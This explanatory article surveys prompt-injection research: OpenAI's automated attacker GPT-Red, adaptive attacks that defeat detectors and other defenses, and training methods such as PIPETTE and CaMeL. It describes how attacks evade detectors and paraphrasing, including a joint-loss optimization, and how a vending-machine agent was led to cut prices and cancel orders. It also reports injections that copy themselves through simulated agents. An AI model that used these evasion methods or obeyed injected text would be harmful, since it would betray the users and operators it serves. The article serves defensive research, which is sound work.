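In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker settled on a narrow set of tricks, so the researchers trained it against many defenders. Attacks that an early version had found for one of nine defenders often failed when replayed on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

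### How GPT-Red compares with people

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on a copy of a public injection competition from late 2025. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports working attacks in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In late 2025, Nasr and colleagues had still judged people more effective than automated methods.

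Training explains only part of the difference, because GPT-Red could also send trial queries to the target. An untrained GPT-5.5 limited to a single attack roughly matched the human testers, and it did much better once it could query the target. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

GPT-Red also worked against a live system, an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practicing on a simulation of it. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. In the price attack, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator.

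### What training on its attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections in the adversarial training of GPT-5.6. The best-known result, a failure rate of 0.05%, applies only to direct injections, in which the attacker writes a message in the conversation itself to override higher-priority instructions. An email assistant faces indirect injections, and the results for those vary much more:

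| Test of GPT-5.6 | Kind of injection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct attacks | Direct | 0.05% succeeded |
| Text imitating the model's own reasoning | Direct | Under 10% succeeded, from about 95% on GPT-5.1 |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition scenarios | Indirect | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attacks from the competition | Indirect | None succeeded |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a task domain kept out of training | Indirect | Defender succeeded in just over 50% to 89% of cases |

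OpenAI also reports over 97% accuracy on several indirect benchmarks for browsing and developer tools. Scores were lowest on the most demanding test, in which the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks, kept all agentic coding tasks out of the training, and tested it on the stronger half. Some of the lost points come from grading errors and ambiguous cases rather than successful attacks, but GPT-5.6 is still clearly less reliable on unfamiliar indirect attacks than the 0.05% figure suggests.

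The 84% and 4% in the competition results also aren't directly comparable, because the first is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a working attack and the second is the average success rate of its attempts. GPT-Red had finished training before OpenAI used it on GPT-5.6. It could adapt its injections by querying the new model, but its weights had not adapted to that model's defenses, so a newly trained attacker might do better. On the other hand, the test left out the additional safeguards around the model in OpenAI's products.

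OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and did not simply refuse more requests. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests with the same attacker because the company keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent misuse. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) describes GPT-Red as too effective to release. The code for AutoInject, RL-Hammer and PISmith is public, so other researchers can apply those methods to new models.

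Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had since found injections that made simulated agents copy the injections into their own emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models against such attacks. Indirect injections also still succeed more often than direct ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported in October that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injections (about one failure in 10,000) and 97.13% robust to indirect ones (about one in 35).

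## Do defenses built on known attacks hold against generated ones?

Most do not. Since 2025, several research groups have taken defenses that did well against known injections and broken most of them by generating new injections for each defense. The few that held up tend to give the attacker's text little influence over what the agent does.

Some defenses use a detector, usually a small classifier trained on known injections, to flag suspicious text. Others leave the text in place and try to make the model ignore it, either through the prompt or through adversarial training, as with Meta-SecAlign. Prompt-based methods include marking fetched text with special symbols (spotlighting) and repeating the user's request after it (sandwiching). A third approach restricts what untrusted data can influence, for instance by fixing the agent's tool calls before it opens any email. Detectors and adversarially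 trained models depend on how well their training examples represent future attacks, whereas a fixed list of tool calls stays the same whatever the email contains.

### Attacks built for one defense at a time

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defenses that detect injections or try to make the model ignore them. They used 100 cases from InjecAgent and two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each case, a gradient search added a string to a handwritten injection, and the researchers designed the search around the defense. Against a detector, the search minimized two losses together:

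α × (attack loss) + (1 − α) × (detection loss)

The detection loss falls as the detector becomes more confident that the text is harmless, and α sets how much weight this loss gets. Getting past paraphrasing, a defense that rewrites fetched text to break up optimized strings, took two searches. One found a string that made the agent follow the injection, and the other found a string that made the paraphrasing model reproduce the injection unchanged.

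The attack success rate exceeded 50% against all eight defenses on Vicuna-7B and the six that applied to Llama-3-8B. A fine-tuned detector that had flagged 61% of the original injections flagged 1% of the new ones on Vicuna-7B and 10% on Llama-3-8B. Against paraphrasing on Llama-3-8B, strings adapted to the defense succeeded in 54% of cases, compared with 8% for strings optimized without regard to it.

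These attackers could read the weights of both the agent and the defense, and they optimized each string on the same case they tested it on. The models were also small and old, and no test combined two defenses.

Google DeepMind's tests removed several of these advantages. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) attacked Gemini 2.0 Flash without gradients, and each injection had to work across many conversations. In the main scenario, a user asks for a summary of a calendar invitation, and the injection tries to make the model copy the user's passport number, mentioned earlier in the conversation, into an event that the attacker can read. The researchers first used three search methods to optimize injections against the undefended model, and tested those injections with each defense switched on. They then repeated the searches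 with the defense in place, so the attack could adapt to the defended system's responses. The table gives the success rate of the best injection from any of the three searches, with one attempt per conversation.

| Defense | Optimized without the defense | Optimized against the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | 77.4% | 95.2% |
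| Model reviews its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Classifier compares response with fetched text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Warning placed after fetched text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Classifier compares response with user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Optimizing injections against the defense worked at least as well as optimizing them without it in 16 of the 24 pairings of a defense with a search method. Where it did worse, Shi and colleagues suspect that the defense made the search's feedback noisy without making the system safer. An attacker can use whichever injection works, so the higher figure in each row is the better measure of a defense. By that measure, the classifier that compares the response with the fetched text let through 68% of attacks; the lower figure was 15%.

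The warning and the last classifier remained effective. The warning instructs the model not to reveal private information, which is inconvenient for a user who wants to send a passport number to a travel agent. The classifier sees only the user's request and the proposed response, not the untrusted data, so the attacker cannot influence it directly. Shi and colleagues caution that both results may depend on the simple scenario, in which the attacker needs just one extra tool call.

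### Twelve defenses, several methods of attack

Nasr and colleagues covered more defenses and used stronger attackers. Two of their twelve defenses address jailbreaks, and reinforcement learning broke those in 98% and 100% of cases. The other ten address prompt injection. The researchers tested eight of these on 80 AgentDojo cases with their evolutionary search, which could make up to 800 attempts per case. Seven of the eight are add-ons that work with any model, and these are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

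| Defense | Template, one attempt | Search, up to 800 attempts | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON (second run of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

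Part of the gap between the two attack columns comes from the extra attempts. But successful searches took a median of 13 to 46 attempts, depending on the defense, far fewer than 800. PIGuard held up best, but it cut the number of user tasks the agent completed by about half.

The eighth defense, Meta-SecAlign-70B, is itself a model. The template succeeded against it in 5% of cases and the search in 96%. AutoInject's success rate was far lower, but it was tested on harder cases and used a much smaller attacker model. With GPT-5 Mini, the template never succeeded, with or without a defense, so a static test would have shown no difference between using any of the defenses and using none. The search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defense and in 47% to 81% with one.

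Against the remaining two injection defenses, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacker on tasks without tools. The attacker broke StruQ, an adversarially trained model, in every case, but it only had to make the model output a fixed phrase. It also bypassed DataSentinel, a detector that checks whether fetched text stops a model from repeating a secret key.

More than 500 people attacked the same defenses in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the search ran once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75% of them.

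Because these studies used different models and goals, they don't show how far static tests typically overstate a defense. He, Wang and colleagues measured this in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026). For each defense on Qwen3-4B, they compared the highest success rate under any static attack with the highest under any of six adaptive attacks, which revise injections after observing the defended agent. Averaged across defenses, the highest rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was smaller, 11.5 percentage points.

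The two Qwen figures come from different cases, 420 for the static attacks and 40 for the adaptive ones. The researchers chose the 40 because the undefended model was vulnerable there, which could inflate the gap. But if easier cases were the whole explanation, attacks on the undefended model should also have succeeded more often, and their average success rate was about the same in both tests (33.3% static, 32.1% adaptive). With PIGuard, the average rose from 3.3% to 33.8%, and with MELON, from 3.9% to 20.8%. The largest increases were among defenses that had stopped nearly all the static attacks, while Spotlighting's average barely changed (29.1% and 28.3%) because it had stopped few to begin with.

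### Do these tests give attackers too much?

Zhan and colleagues assumed that the attacker can read the model's weights, and Nasr and colleagues fed a detector's confidence score back to their search. An attacker who emails a stranger's assistant cannot read the weights and would not normally see the score. Some attacks required much less access. Shi and colleagues' tree search used only Gemini's output, and it produced the most effective injection against several defenses. They estimated that a highly successful injection against the undefended model cost under $10.

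The usual reply goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. If a defense works only while its design is secret, one leak exposes every user. A company can replace a leaked password in minutes, but not the design of a defense built into its product.

Keeping MELON's design secret from the attacker helped the defense only a little. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a hidden request to summarize the fetched data. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the data, and MELON flags an injection. On Llama-3.3-70B, a search with no knowledge of this design succeeded in 76% of cases, because some injections happened to work only with the real request. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search a full description of MELON, it produced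 injections designed to act differently during a summary and succeeded in 95% of cases.

Still, success rates against determined attackers don't predict everyday losses. Shi and colleagues tested without rate limits or monitoring, either of which could stop an attacker who sends hundreds of trial messages. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, as long as detectors aren't the only defense.

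### Does training on generated attacks close the gap?

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of generated injections that had worked in simulated conversations. A set of attacks optimized against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues then searched for new injections against Gemini 2.5. In the calendar scenario, whose tool they had kept out of the training, the best injection succeeded in 94.6% of conversations. In an email scenario, whose tool was in the training, the highest success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%.

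The training worked far better against some attacks than others. The success rate of injections padded with random tokens fell from 75% to 4% in the email scenario and from 99% to zero in the calendar scenario, but fluent injections often still worked. Adding the warning to the trained model cut the success rate of the strongest calendar attack from 94.6% to 6.2%, so the two defenses complemented each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also less reliable against kinds of indirect attack missing from its training.

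Training a model on more successful injections does not necessarily make it more resistant to new ones. In *PIPETTE* (November 2026), He and colleagues ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on the same 560 training tasks and collected every injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith found 7,132 and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each set, then tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three unfamiliar attacks, one static and two that could make about 250 attempts per task. Under the most successful of these attacks, the copy trained on PISmith's injections carried out the injected task in 19 of the 40 cases, compared with 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

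They repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and with a second training method, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates recorded correct behavior. The last column of the table below shows the results with attacks from PIPETTE, their own attack method.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
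| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's set did worse in three of the four rows, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks. The third, 11 versus 19, would arise by chance about one time in ten if the sets were equally good and the tasks independent. It is safer to conclude that PISmith's extra attacks brought no visible benefit than that they did harm.

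He and colleagues think the extra attacks were mostly old strategies in new wording, where a strategy is a way of diverting a model from the user's task, such as pretending that the task is already finished. RL-Hammer's optional diversity rewards compare wording or overall meaning, and PISmith's variety bonus measures how unpredictable the next token is. An attacker model can earn either one by rephrasing a strategy that already works. A model trained on many rewordings of one strategy may learn to resist only that strategy.

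To check this, the researchers had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful injection, and built a dictionary of recurring strategies from the descriptions. Another language model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explained attacks from an unrelated method. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score leveled off near 0.2, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early rounds, although both kept finding injections that worked. These results fit the explanation that the methods repeat strategies, but nobody has checked the model's scores against human judgment, and the researchers do not claim that repetition is the only cause.

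### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE builds this score into the attacker's training. Besides the usual reward for success, an injection earns:

coverage reward = success × (1 − explained)

Success is 1 or 0, and "explained" is how fully the current dictionary accounts for the injection. For example, a working injection with an explained score of 0.9 gets an extra 0.1, one with a score of 0.2 gets an extra 0.8, and a failed one gets nothing, however original. The program regularly rebuilds the dictionary and keeps the old strategies in it, so the attacker gains little by reusing them. On Qwen3-4B, this attacker found 8,299 working injections, more than PISmith, and its explained score on the unrelated attacks reached about 0.6. Training on its attacks gave the best result in every row of the table.

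The defender's training also changed. Before each action, the model has to check whether the latest data contains an instruction and whether its planned tool calls serve the user's request. To keep it from simply giving up when data looks suspicious, PIPETTE also scores individual tokens:

token score = log [ P(token | hint to ignore the injection) / P(token | hint to obey it) ]

In the email example, the tokens of a call that sends the stranger a file are more likely with the hint to obey, so they get a negative score. The tokens of the requested summary get a positive score. The hints are used only during training. Without an attack, utility stayed within about three percentage points of the original on all four models tested, and rose on two.

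He and colleagues tested the complete method against adaptive attacks on three models, which did not include the Qwen3-4B used in the earlier comparison. The two searches again made about 250 attempts per task, and they succeeded in 0% to 10% of 40 tasks. The highest rate was on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, where the same search had succeeded in 92.5% of tasks before the training. This is a large improvement, even though four successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%.

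A stronger attacker might do much better. The searches used a 4-billion-parameter model to write injections, with standard instructions that did not mention how PIPETTE works. The same setup succeeded in only 12.5% of tasks against the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, whereas Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against the 70-billion-parameter version with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker. The models and tasks differ, but a low success rate for a weak attacker doesn't show that a defense would hold against a stronger one. PIPETTE also collects its attacks from the model before hardening it, so it cannot find weaknesses that the hardening creates.

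### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues took a different approach in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads the untrusted data and extracts what the plan needs, but has no tools. If the request is to summarize the morning's email, the plan might be to fetch the messages, summarize them and show the result. The stranger's message can't add a step that sends a file, however well a search has optimized its wording.

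This guarantee covers only which actions the agent takes, so the stranger could still get a false statement into the summary. If the plan already includes emailing an address found in the inbox, the stranger could also do harm by supplying a false address, unless another rule restricts where the data may go.

Planning before reading any outside data makes an assistant less flexible. If a user asks it to do whatever the landlord's latest email requires, it can't plan the task without reading the email. In one-attempt static tests on Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues found that CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 33.3% to 1.7%, but utility fell from 62% to 58% without an attack and from 44% to 37% under attack. The model trained with PIPETTE had 65% utility without an attack and 58% under attack, with a 0.5% attack success rate. A small model may write poor plans, so CaMeL might lose less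 utility with a stronger one.

We have learned little about such designs from adaptive tests so far. Nasr and colleagues left them out because the injection arrives after the plan is fixed, so the attack was certain to fail in most of their scenarios. In the June study, He and colleagues also left them out, arguing that a fair comparison needs tasks in which the agent has to use untrusted data to decide what to do next.
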